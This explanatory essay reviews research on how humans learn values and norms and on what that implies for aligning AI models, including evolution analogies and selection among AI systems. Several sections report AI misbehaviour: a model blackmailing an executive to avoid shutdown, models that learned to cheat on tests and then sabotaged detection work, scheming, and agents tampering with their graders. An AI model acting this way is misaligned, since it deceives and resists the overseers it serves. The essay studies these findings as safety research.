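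Commenters on the essay suggested two ways around the obstacle. First, a simple inborn circuit could initially respond to roughly the same things as a learned concept, which would later take over. Imprinting seems to work this way. A young bird follows a conspicuous moving thing, usually its mother, and learns to recognise her in particular. Second, animals regulated hunger, temperature and danger long before they had complex brains. Genes could therefore specify many goals in terms of the body's state, and the brain could learn which things in the world affect it.

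Turner accepted that evolution did not have to start from scratch, but he did not see how signals from the body would make love of family much easier to specify. The proposals still weaken his conclusion, because although genes may be unable to address the concept of fairness directly, they could supply something simpler that learning attaches to it.

### How disapproval could come to matter

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind at the Astera Institute, published a detailed proposal of this kind in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and later as a preprint, revised in May 2026. He divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex, starts out with random connections and learns from experience. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits, including the inborn drives that make pain bad and eating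 when hungry good. This second system can't understand a sentence such as "my host dislikes boots indoors".

In Byrnes's account, the second system has crude detectors for things like scuttling spiders, human faces and voices. Each detector triggers a reaction, and nearby groups of cells learn to predict that reaction from whatever the person is thinking. After a few encounters with spiders, these predictors respond to the word "spider" or to a dark corner of the cellar, and can set off the fear themselves. A learned concept can therefore trigger an inborn reaction without genes specifying where the brain stores that concept.

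The predictors must also learn from the right thought. If a man is thinking about lunch when a spider runs across the wall, he could learn to fear lunch. Byrnes suggests that the detector prevents this by drawing his attention to the spider, and that the predictor learns only while he is attending to what he sees.

Other people's feelings are harder to detect. Byrnes thinks that when the visitor looks at her host, her brain briefly stops attending to signals from her own body, and the part of her cortex that represents feelings settles on the one that fits the host, displeasure. A predictor that learned from her own displeasure responds to this too. Since a face detector has also fired, the inborn system can treat the displeasure as someone else's. This takes a fraction of a second, and she doesn't have to imagine being the host.

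Her reaction depends on who the other person is. Leaving out some refinements, the reward she gets is

reward = a × f × e

where e is how pleased the other person seems, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is how much seems to be at stake. Suppose her host seems displeased, so that e is −2. If he is a friendly neighbour, with a = 1 and f = 1, the reward is −2. If he is her boss, and a is 3, it is −6. If he is an enemy, with a = 1 and f = −1, it is +2, and she enjoys his annoyance.

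Byrnes argues that the circuit that makes people care how others feel also makes them care what others think of them. This is because it responds most strongly when someone turns towards them, meets their eye or calls to them, which is usually when that person is thinking about them. He calls pleasure in a friend's happiness "sympathy reward" (*Social drives 1*) and pleasure in being liked or admired "approval reward" (*Social drives 2*).

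Approval reward would explain why people follow some norms they know and ignore others. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds but pay little attention to the norms of 40-year-olds, whose approval matters less to them. The visitor might start taking off her boots if she came to admire her hosts. Imagining a friend's reaction also brings a faint reward, which could help explain why people follow norms when nobody is watching.

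A person without the drive would still know the norms. In the discussion of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes attributes sociopathy mostly to very weak approval and sympathy rewards. He thinks some sociopathic people still seek dominance because the desire for it comes from a different drive.

Byrnes makes clear that much of this is speculation. He is very confident about the two systems, the detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about the reading of other people's feelings. He is much less confident about his account of the social drives, which he calls "oversimplified at best". As far as he knows, nobody has found the cells that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. Rats provide some indirect evidence, since they free trapped rats only when they feel friendly towards them, but he allows that the rescuers may just find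 another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

A commenter on *Social drives 2* pointed out that approval doesn't obviously explain why people began to punish violations of norms. A person can win approval by punishing dishonesty only if others already understand that punishers value honesty. Byrnes replied that punishment could start from ordinary conflicts, such as two sisters getting angry with each other because they want different food for dinner. Onlookers would learn that people get angry at those who do things they dislike. Someone could then show that she shared a friend's taste for baggy jeans by mocking a stranger in tight ones. The explanation is plausible, but Byrnes has not worked out how a quarrel leads the brain to start treating a friend as an enemy.

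The claim that approval works as a reward doesn't depend on these details. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have reinforced and punished behaviour since early in human history, which helped pass norms on. This fits the experiments Heyes reviewed, in which hearing that others agreed activated people's reward systems. However, the paper counts any regularity in behaviour as a norm, so it better explains why people come to act alike than why they think some actions are incorrect.

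### Values as reinforced responses

Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, describes how such rewards might turn into values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Turner was then working, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Similar situations later bring those thoughts back and make the person more likely to act on them. In shard theory, each such influence on a person's actions is a "shard", and the person's values consist of many shards.

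Suppose a girl takes off her shoes in her grandmother's hall one time in five, and her grandmother smiles whenever she does. If each smile closes a quarter of the gap between her current chance of doing it and 100%, the chance rises from 20% to 40%, then to 55%, and after ten smiles to about 95%. In a stranger's house, where fewer things remind her of those occasions, the smiles have less influence. This would explain how someone could follow a rule at home without thinking and disregard a similar rule abroad.

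On this theory, rewards shape the girl's values, but she comes to value people and things in the world, not necessarily the reward itself. The smiles strengthened thoughts about her grandmother, so she might refuse a pill that gave her the same pleasure without the visit.

The theory is easier to apply to habits than to values that people learn mainly through language. After reading one article, a teenager may come to care about famine in a country she has never visited. Shard theorists could say that the article activated older influences, such as sympathy for hungry people she knows. But unless they can predict which influences an article will activate, the theory fits almost any outcome.

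### What heritability figures do and do not show

Miller objects that shard theory gives genes too small a role. Twin studies have found that genetic differences help explain differences in people's political, religious and moral values, while growing up in the same home often explains little. He cites a review of twin studies covering more than 14 million pairs, in which heritability averaged 0.49 across all kinds of traits.

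Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in a particular population, that is associated with genetic differences. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose the importance people attach to tradition correlates at 0.5 between identical twins and 0.3 between fraternal twins. A common method doubles the difference between the two correlations, which gives a heritability of 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4. It assigns another 0.1 of the variation to the shared home and the remaining 0.5 to everything else, including measurement error. The method assumes, among other things, that other people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

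A heritability of 0.4 for respect for tradition means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation among people, not 40% of any one person's respect for tradition. The figure also depends on how much people's surroundings differ. If genetic differences contribute 4 units of variation and everything else contributes 6, heritability is 4/10, or 40%. If a country then halves the other variation by giving everyone a more similar upbringing, heritability rises to 4/7, or 57%, although nobody's genes have changed.

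Heritability also doesn't measure how much of a trait is inborn. Genes cause nearly everyone to develop two legs, but most differences in the number of legs come from accidents and illness, so the heritability of leg number is low. A value can also be heritable even if no gene encodes anything like it. For example, a girl who inherits a tendency to find approval more rewarding might spend more time pleasing her grandparents and come to value their traditions. Her identical twin would probably inherit the same tendency and could end up with similar values, even if raised in another home.

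Miller's strongest point is that the heritability of many traits rises with age. He argues that if genes only set up some crude rewards before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates. One study found that the heritability of children's helpfulness rose between the ages of 2 and 7. Byrnes answers in the discussion of *Social drives 2* that people keep trying different ways of living and return to those that feel rewarding, so differences in their inborn drives can have more effect as they get older.

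Miller also argues that if genes couldn't encode anything they can't "scan", they couldn't build a heart or a spine. This misses Turner's point, which is about concepts that people learn from experience, because a heart forms without learning. Miller's evidence that genes influence wiring throughout the cortex is a stronger objection, since Pope and Turner assume that most of it starts out random. But genes could affect how strongly two regions connect without giving either of them a concept of fairness. The evidence shows that people differ from birth in what they find rewarding or easy to learn, but not that they are born with their values.

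### Can training take the place of drives?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues that a language model's values differ in kind from a person's because the model has no body for inborn drives to protect. Living things must constantly rebuild themselves from food and energy or die. Natural selection has therefore given them internal checks that reject dangerous actions in advance, such as an aversion to bitter berries, many of which are poisonous. He counts people's beliefs and social norms as more abstract checks of the same kind.

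Heylighen argues that a model learns from text to imitate human value judgements very well, but has only "acquired preferences". If the electricity fails, the model stops and does nothing to restore the supply. Its goals come from its users. He concludes that people should not expect it to seek power, and should worry more that it will try too hard to please its users, for instance by encouraging their delusions. He thinks the main challenge is to make models apply the ethical values they have already learned.

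An alternative view is that post-training does for a model some of what drives do for a person. A base model can continue a story as an honest clerk or as a swindler. Post-training makes some kinds of response more likely across many situations, and so affects which norms from its training text the model follows. This could happen without feelings, just as shard theory's account of reinforcement doesn't depend on how a reward feels.

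Heylighen accepts part of this, since he describes reinforcement learning as a faster version of evolution's trial and error. But he denies that it produces a drive, because nothing is at stake for the model. The lack of a drive matters for whether a model can suffer, but less for how it behaves. A system with no wish to survive might still resist being switched off in order to finish a task. Heylighen allows that models can form goals that serve a user's goal, and such goals could be enough to cause harm.

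A person keeps learning from her drives throughout her life, whereas a model's parameters usually stay fixed once post-training ends and developers release it. If a user objects to something the model does, it can take the objection into account in that conversation, but it remains just as likely to do the same thing to someone else.

Heylighen also argues that a language model's intelligence can't be separated from its values. He reasons that no system could work out every consequence of every action, so a model needs something like human values to judge what is relevant, and it absorbs these along with its knowledge. If he is right, it should be difficult to change a model's values greatly without damaging its abilities.

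### Stated values and choices

Several experiments have compared the values models say they hold with the actions they choose. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models how far they agreed with 56 values in settings that combined 12 countries with 11 social topics. For each value, the models then chose between an action consistent with it and one opposed to it. Their choices often did not match the values they had endorsed, and the size of the gap varied between models and settings. However, choosing between two written actions is much like answering a questionnaire, so the mismatch may partly reflect how models respond to different kinds of questions.

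Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave models more freedom to act in *Agentic Misalignment*, an Anthropic study of 16 models. In one simulation, a model managing a company's email discovered that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Some models noted in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. Instructions that prohibited using personal information as leverage, among other things, reduced the rate from 96% to 37%.

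The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other ways of avoiding the shutdown, and the models may have treated it as fiction. In a version where Claude Opus 4 considered whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 7% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested. This makes it less likely that the model resorted to blackmail because it thought the situation was fictional, but the beliefs a model states may not determine its behaviour.

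These models are now old, and their rates of blackmail are weak evidence about current systems, but the general problem persists. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

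A gap between knowing and doing doesn't always mean that a model has a conflicting goal. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues had small models choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards, which requires trying unfamiliar options as well as repeating successful ones. One model worked out the right method in 87% of cases. When its reasoning was correct, it still chose the best action only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose whichever option had given the highest reward so far. Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning narrowed the gap. The small model that Li and colleagues trained for the simulated café had a similar gap. It could judge other agents' moves but did not use this skill to learn a new norm.

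Such failures can look like indifference to a norm from the outside. To tell them apart, researchers could vary how much the model would gain by breaking the norm while keeping the task equally difficult. If the model breaks the norm more often when it would gain more, a conflicting goal is a better explanation than a failure to turn reasoning into action.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

Post-training can also make a model disregard norms that nobody mentioned during training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code with hidden security flaws. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to humans, compared with almost none of the original model's. On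 a wider set of questions, the figure was about 6%.

Fine-tuning on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone did not cause it. One possible explanation is that malicious authors are more likely to write code that secretly harms users, so the easiest way for the model to predict such code may be to become more likely to write like a malicious person on any subject. This fits Lazar's suggestion that a base model contains many possible characters and post-training selects among them.

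Later work supports this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest in text by or about morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers worse, and suppressing it improved them. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the damage. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect using bad medical, financial and sporting advice instead of code, and up to 40% of the resulting models' answers were harmful. Betley's team published an expanded version of their study in *Nature* in 2026, reporting rates as high as 50% for a newer model, GPT-4.1.

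These results count against Heylighen's claim that intelligence and values can't be separated in language models. The fine-tuned models could still hold a coherent conversation and presumably still had the information about human norms they had acquired from billions of pages of text. A few thousand examples were enough to change how they used that information. The results also show a weakness in treating post-training as a substitute for drives, because developers may reinforce something much broader than they intend.

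The researchers in these experiments deliberately chose harmful examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, tested whether the same thing could happen when a model learned to cheat in training. They gave a model documents describing ways to pass coding tests without solving the problems, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks Anthropic had used to train real models. As it learned to cheat, it became more willing to deceive its developers and cooperate with malicious users. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it sabotaged the work in 12% of runs.

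Ordinary training on human ratings of conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these particular exercises worked better. It cheated as much as before, but the spread to other kinds of misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The rewards reinforced the same actions in both cases, but what the model learned from them depended on whether those actions broke a norm. Similarly, a child who bluffs at cards because the game allows it need not learn that lying is fine.

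## Natural selection and culture as analogies for training

The models that learned to cheat on coding tests picked up something much broader than their developers had rewarded. Writers on AI safety had predicted such mismatches years earlier, partly by comparing training with natural selection. Selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, yet people care about friends, music and justice, and many choose to have no children. The implications for AI depend on whether training a model resembles evolving a species. Some researchers think it is more like raising a person.

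### The argument from inclusive genetic fitness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, makes the pessimistic case. Natural selection applied one simple standard, inclusive genetic fitness, to all of our ancestors, but people don't try to maximise their fitness. For example, selection favoured sexual desire because sex led to children, but couples use contraception to enjoy sex without conceiving. Yudkowsky concludes that training a system on an exact standard, however intensively, doesn't make it pursue that standard once conditions change.

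The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) why such mismatches might be common. A creature can do well by pursuing a proxy, something that usually correlates with the standard, and proxies are often simpler to learn. Until recently nobody had the concept of a gene, so a mind that aimed to pass on its genes would have been very hard to evolve. Creatures that avoided injury and wanted sex were much easier to evolve.

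Suppose one woman wants five children and another wants only sex. Without contraception, each has five children, so selection favours neither desire. With contraception, the first still has five and the second has none. Similarly, an agent trained in mazes where every exit is green could learn to look for exits or for green things, and its score would be the same either way until someone put a green plant in the maze. This can happen even though the agent is scored on exactly what the developers wanted, which is leaving the maze.

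An online essay, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, objects that people are not so far from pursuing fitness, since most want a future that contains many people like themselves. It adds that a stronger urge to reproduce might even have left fewer people alive in 2026, because people's other interests did so much to help their offspring survive.

That may be true of the total population, but selection depends on relative success. If a woman invents a plough that lets every family in her valley raise one more child, the population grows, but her genes don't become more common within it. Wanting there to be many people like oneself is also a weak version of the standard, since strangers' children satisfy it. Human evolution still shows that a selection process can produce creatures with aims other than spreading their genes. Whether training usually has a similar result depends on why selection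 had this result in humans.

### Whether kindness was an accident

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares go further in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that human kindness resulted from particular facts about our ancestors, so an AI has no reason to share it. For example, people wince when they see someone drop a rock on a toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that our ancestors needed to predict each other to tell friends from enemies, and that the easiest way was to use their own brains as models of other people's. Imagining another person's thoughts was never fully separate from having their own feelings, so people came to feel some of each other's pain.

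This shortcut works only between similar brains. An AI has no toes and no nerves that signal pain, so it has to learn about human pain from scratch, and it could learn this without wincing when someone is hurt. Other species might also have evolved differently. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups, and who care about others strictly by relatedness, 50% for one relative and 12.5% for another. Humans instead evolved loose feelings of friendship and family love that can extend to strangers.

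Human values also depend on accidents of cultural history. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the Christian belief that God made all human beings helped end slavery, and they doubt that every cultural history would have led people to the same view. They also reject the idea of raising an AI like a child, arguing that a human upbringing works only on a human brain.

Their explanation of empathy is a guess, as they say, though it resembles Byrnes's proposal about how people read each other's feelings. It is a good argument against the idea that any sufficiently intelligent system will turn out kind, but it doesn't show that a system can't become kind in another way. They compare an AI to a robot arm, which works without blood. But a robot arm can still lift things, and a model might likewise be considerate without wincing at another's pain. Kindness in people was probably a side effect of selection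 for something else, whereas developers can reward considerate behaviour directly.

A language model's representations of other people's characters may influence its own conduct. The pattern that Wang and colleagues linked to dubious characters in text also affected GPT-4o's own answers, so the two are not fully separate. This overlap could make a model decent as easily as malicious, so it doesn't guarantee kindness, but it weakens the claim that a model's knowledge of people has no connection with how it behaves.

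### Evolving a species or raising a person

Quintin Pope, who helped develop shard theory, thinks the pessimistic argument from inclusive genetic fitness is wrong to compare training with natural selection. He compares training with a person's learning instead. Natural selection affected people's values only indirectly. It changed which genes were common, genes gave people inborn drives and a way of learning, and each person's values then formed from experience. If we knew a woman's drives, how her brain learns and everything that had happened to her, we would learn nothing more about her values from knowing about evolution.

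| | Natural selection | A person's learning | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | How common each gene is in a population | Connections between brain cells | The model's parameters |
| Signal | Which individuals leave more descendants | Prediction errors, and rewards such as food, relief from pain and approval | Prediction errors on text, then examples, ratings and other rewards |
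| How often | Once a generation | At least twice a second, on Pope's cautious assumption | After each batch of examples |
| Result | Newborns with certain drives and ways of learning | An adult with particular values and habits | A model that tends to behave in particular ways |

Pope also argues that human learning provides far more evidence than evolution does. The human species evolved only once, under pressures that researchers can only partly reconstruct, but billions of people have formed values under different conditions, and researchers can study them now. In forming his expectations, he initially gave human learning about 60% of the weight, evolution about 4%, and the rest to sources such as economics and experiments on AI. He later shifted much of the weight to experiments on AI.

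His strongest point is that selection could not have made fitness a human goal. Selection acts only on differences between individuals, and no ancestor could have cared about inclusive genetic fitness more than another did, because none had the concept. A language model, by contrast, encounters the concepts of honesty and human welfare throughout its training text.

In Pope's view, contraception doesn't show how a trained system fails in a new environment, because a modern woman is a new learner who grew up in different surroundings, not an ancestral woman who has moved to a city. This is right about her values but less so about her drives, which selection shaped in one environment and now operate in another. For example, the taste for sugar that once led people to ripe fruit now leads them to fizzy drinks. The counterpart in AI is a reward model that developers fit to one set of responses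 and then use to train a model on very different ones. The comparison with evolution may therefore still be a useful warning about using rewards in situations they weren't fitted to.

In *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), the linguists Marc van Oostendorp and Roberta D'Alessandro defend the opposite comparison, though for language rather than values. They describe training as very fast evolution, in which the model starts as random numbers, each adjustment is a small mutation, and text is the environment. They note that a person would need thousands of years to read GPT-3's training text, which is far more than a child takes in.

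They define evolution as blind variation and selection acting on populations over generations, which weakens their comparison with training. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains language models, calculates which way to change each parameter to lower the error, so its changes are not blind, and it usually adjusts a single model. But unlike Pope's comparison, theirs draws attention to the drives, shaped by selection, that a baby inherits. A model starts with no such drives, and its developers have to choose its rewards.

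Pope claims that people's values have a lot to do with the experiences they found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs would not use great power to create a world without dogs. He doesn't claim that people simply value whatever their brains reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they loved.

This is encouraging for values that involve familiar things, but less so for a value such as doing what is right, which many people hold even though philosophers disagree about what it means. Developers who reward a model for answers that sound ethical might get a model that cares about sounding ethical, much as some people care more about their reputation than about their conduct.

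### What would have to match

Training and evolution both keep whatever does well by some standard, and that similarity is enough to show that training for a goal can produce something else. The stronger conclusion, that training usually goes wrong in this way, also requires the causes to match. Selection reached people's values only through their genes, and our ancestors lacked the concept of genetic fitness, which they would have needed in order to value it. Neither is true of a language model learning about honesty. Selection was also too slow to respond when contraception arrived, and this cause has a closer match in language models, because a released model's parameters usually stay fixed.

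Unlike natural selection, developers can also look for cases where a proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour, and train on them. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith suggests training episodes that penalise a model for pursuing curiosity or power. He warns that developers may not think of every proxy, and that such training works best before a model understands that it is in training.

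After that, having the right concepts is no longer enough. Such a model could do well because it shares its developers' goals, because it wants high scores for their own sake, or because it has other goals and expects good behaviour now to bring it power later. Carlsmith calls the last case scheming. He estimated a roughly 25% chance that ordinary methods would produce it in a capable, goal-directed model that understood its situation.

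To illustrate these outcomes, he imagines freezing human technology at its present level and letting natural selection act on people for a vastly longer time. The people who came to dominate might value inclusive genetic fitness itself, or something close to it, such as having as many children as possible. Or they might have quite different long-term goals and spread their genes to gain the power to pursue them.

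Carlsmith then lists factors that confound the comparison. Selection acts on values only indirectly, through genomes that build the brains that learn them. Culture accumulates, and some ideas spread better than others, which affects how populations change. Nothing in the human case clearly corresponds to an AI's chance of escaping or taking over later. He thinks the comparison would be closer if selection acted directly on whole brains that already had all the relevant concepts, and closer still if it had done so from the beginning. Even then, he is unsure which kind of person would dominate.

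Another possible difference is that training is better than evolution at finding a path to any design that scores well. Both proceed by small steps, which in evolution may be why animals have no wheels. Carlsmith guesses that the path affects the outcome in training too, though he cites experiments in which the trained models looked much like a random sample of all the models that would have performed well.

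His version of the comparison helps us think of possible outcomes, but it gives little evidence about how likely each one is. Experiments on training, such as those on models that learned to cheat, give better evidence about that.

### Culture and the "sharp left turn"

Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for a predicted point at which an AI's capabilities suddenly improve across many fields while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Supporters of the idea often cite human history. People went from stone tools to spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards, with little change in their brains, and their behaviour moved away from what selection had favoured. If training resembles selection, a model could go through something similar.

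Pope explains the human case through cultural transmission. When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost, and its offspring inherit only its genes. Culture let people pass on some of what they had learned, so each generation could start from the previous one's discoveries.

Pope illustrates the effect with a rough calculation. A brain that makes two adjustments a second makes over 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. If only one part in 10,000 of this learning enters the culture, that is still equivalent to more than 120,000 adjustments, while natural selection has made one. He concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The number means little, because it treats one adjustment in one brain as equal to a round of selection on a whole population. But his explanation requires only that a huge amount of learning used to be lost.

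Training language models involves no comparable waste. Developers train them on humanity's accumulated record from the start, and spend most of their computing power on training instead of searching through millions of ways to learn. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope infers that no untapped source of improvement could suddenly make models billions of times better at learning, and that human history is therefore no reason to expect a sharp left turn.

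He allows that progress could still become very fast if AI systems did AI research or collected their own training data, but he expects this to be less abrupt than the human case and to leave time for experiments. He also expects alignment methods to keep working. He lists eight methods and eleven recent technical advances, and does not expect a catastrophic conflict between any method and any advance. For instance, developers could apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to a model trained with a more efficient balance of data and model size.

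One reply is that models now do a lot of reasoning between updates to their parameters. A model may reason at length about a hard problem, but what it works out is lost when the session ends unless someone saves it, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. If AI systems became much better at keeping and sharing such lessons, they might repeat part of the jump that humans made through culture. The analogy is limited because developers can read a model's written reasoning and train on it, while natural selection had no access to anyone's thoughts. There is also probably far less lost learning to capture in models than there was in animals, since a model learns much more in training than in any one session.

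Pope's account also doesn't explain why culture took off in humans and not in other apes. If a small change in the brain made the difference, a small improvement in a learner once had enormous consequences. A model that crossed some threshold in its ability to do research might have a similar effect, even though it had already learned from the human cultural record.

Pope's argument about alignment methods is weaker than his argument about culture. A method can still be usable on a more capable model but no longer align it. Raters can compare two answers about cinema queues, but if a model proposes a design for a power station that none of them understands, their ratings may only show which answer sounds better. Alignment could therefore fall behind even if capabilities improve steadily. Pope's account of culture removes one reason to expect a sharp left turn, but it does not show that alignment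 will keep up.

### Evolved values as a target

An AI that tries to learn human values needs to know what counts as one. The AI alignment writer Roger Dearnaley thinks evolutionary psychology, the study of how selection shaped the mind, can provide a definition. He defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that nearly all people share because of evolution, such as liking flowers and mild weather, caring about fairness, and not wanting everyone to die.

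These preferences rank some outcomes but leave others open, so societies can differ on questions such as how much freedom to give up for social cohesion. Some of these preferences now do harm, as the taste for sugar does. In those cases, Dearnaley would have AI systems consider what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. He admits that evolutionary psychology can't yet supply the details and that many of its hypotheses are just plausible stories.

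Dearnaley also thinks evolution explains why a base model is a difficult starting point. Living things evolve to protect themselves and their relatives, and people's writing reflects this. A model trained to predict that writing will portray characters who want to survive and get their own way. He suspects that a model that schemes after finding out it will be replaced is showing some of this behaviour. But he thinks developers might be able to train a model that cares only about the welfare of an unrelated species, even though natural selection cannot produce such an animal.

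The claim that models learn self-interest from text requires only that human writing expresses self-interest and that models learn to reproduce it. Both are true, whether or not training resembles evolution. However, the claim predicts only which characters a base model can play, not which one post-training will bring out. The blackmail in Anthropic's simulation could have come from copied self-interest, but the model could also have resisted shutdown in order to finish its task.

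The proposed target is harder to defend, because evolved morality is partly tribal. Critics point out that ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own group are as much a part of human nature as fairness, and that concern for all of humanity developed late. Yudkowsky and Soares's account of how slavery ended supports the latter claim. Dearnaley replies that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear alliances, it makes sense to treat the whole species as one's tribe.

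That is a good reason to care about everyone, but it comes from thinking about consequences, not from evolved intuitions. Someone who cared only about his own tribe could accept the same facts and want more weapons for it. A definition limited to evolved preferences could also leave out much of what people value. If Heyes is right, for instance, people learn even the mental processes they use to think about norms from each other. Evolutionary psychology could help a value learner work out which preferences people share and why, but not which ones to act on when they conflict.

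### Selection among AI systems

A separate line of work claims that selection will act on AI systems themselves, rather than using evolution as a comparison. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that selection will favour selfish systems, which spread at the expense of others. His argument rests on three conditions: AI systems vary, later systems retain features of earlier ones, and some features help systems spread.

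AI systems plausibly meet the conditions for natural selection, since developers copy, modify and deploy models and abandon those that do badly. This argument does not depend on how training adjusts parameters. But selection favours selfishness only if selfish systems spread better, and that depends on who is choosing. Dog breeders, for example, selected for animals that people liked living with. If developers and customers decide which models spread, and can see how each one behaves, they may select for helpfulness. Two mathematical studies from 2026 examine what happens when people see models' behaviour less clearly or have less control over which models spread.

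In 1863 Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses this idea with a model in which each copy of an AI system either spends some of its resources helping people or spends all of them copying itself. A lineage is a family of copies with the same tendency to help. Helping humanity as a whole gives a lineage no advantage over its competitors, because if a thriving human population supports more AI, every lineage benefits.

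Helping can pay off because copies of the same system share weaknesses. A failure may hit all of a lineage's copies at once, and people then restore some of them. If people favour copies that helped, helping works like insurance: the lineage grows more slowly in normal times but loses less in a failure. When people offer no other reward, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is the one in which the share of copies that help is

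p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

or 0 or 1 if the result is outside that range. Here p is the chance of a failure in each round of training and deployment, and c is the fraction of a copy's resources that helping uses up. People restore a helpful copy with probability s, which must be above one half, and any other copy with probability 1 − s. The lineage's own capacity to restore copies, as a fraction of people's, is h.

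Suppose a failure occurs in one round out of ten and helping uses up 20% of a copy's resources. The share that helps is then:

- 50% if people always identify the helpful copies and the lineage can't restore itself;
- 39% if people are right 90% of the time;
- 5% if the lineage also has 30% of people's capacity to restore copies;
- zero if that capacity reaches 35%.

Butler was therefore right only if machines depend on people and people specifically reward the helpful machines. Lo and Zhao add that people may stop checking, because those who check do the work while everyone shares the benefits.

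Even when selection favours some helping, there may be too little of it to benefit people overall. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful copies increase human population growth, that the others reduce it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant. If the two effects are equally large, a lineage in which 39% of copies help does more harm than good. Penalties may not fix this, because when people judge imperfectly, harsh penalties can favour systems that only look compliant or that evade the checks. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

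The formula assumes that copies act independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model facing the same situation. If they all make the same choice, mixing the two behaviours no longer spreads the risk, and the fastest-growing lineage will usually either always help or never help. The result is also only about which behaviour spreads. "Alignment" in this model means providing a service, which a system could do without caring about anyone.

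Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates the selection of models by safety tests. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has one number for how good it looks on the test and another for how much good it does. A belief that looks good but does harm counts as deceptive. Models that score well on the test leave more copies.

In the simplest version, both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of ρ. The initial share of deceptive beliefs is then 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π, which is 25% if the test is uninformative about real effects and still about 10% if the correlation is 0.8. After selection, the share was about 35% with an uninformative test and zero with a perfect one. Selecting more strongly for high scores made little difference to how much good the models did.

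Eicher then sorted beliefs into benign, neutral and deceptive clusters and let new ones enter at random. Under strong selection, test scores rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but the models' real value was slightly negative and a little lower than under weak selection. Making the test better at detecting real value reduced deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points but also lowered scores. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered real value. Combining both measures with random variation reduced deceptive beliefs by about 9 points without lowering scores. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so it's unclear whether all three are necessary.

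When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, about 32% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive, which Eicher calls troubling. This result is less clear than it seems, because some neutral beliefs can also look good and do harm. The share of deceptive beliefs at the start was therefore probably well above 10%.

The simulations also assume that harm affects a model's spread only by changing its test score. But people often stop using a product that visibly harms them. The results are therefore most relevant to harm that users don't notice or that falls on someone else, as when an assistant flatters its user or helps them deceive a third person.
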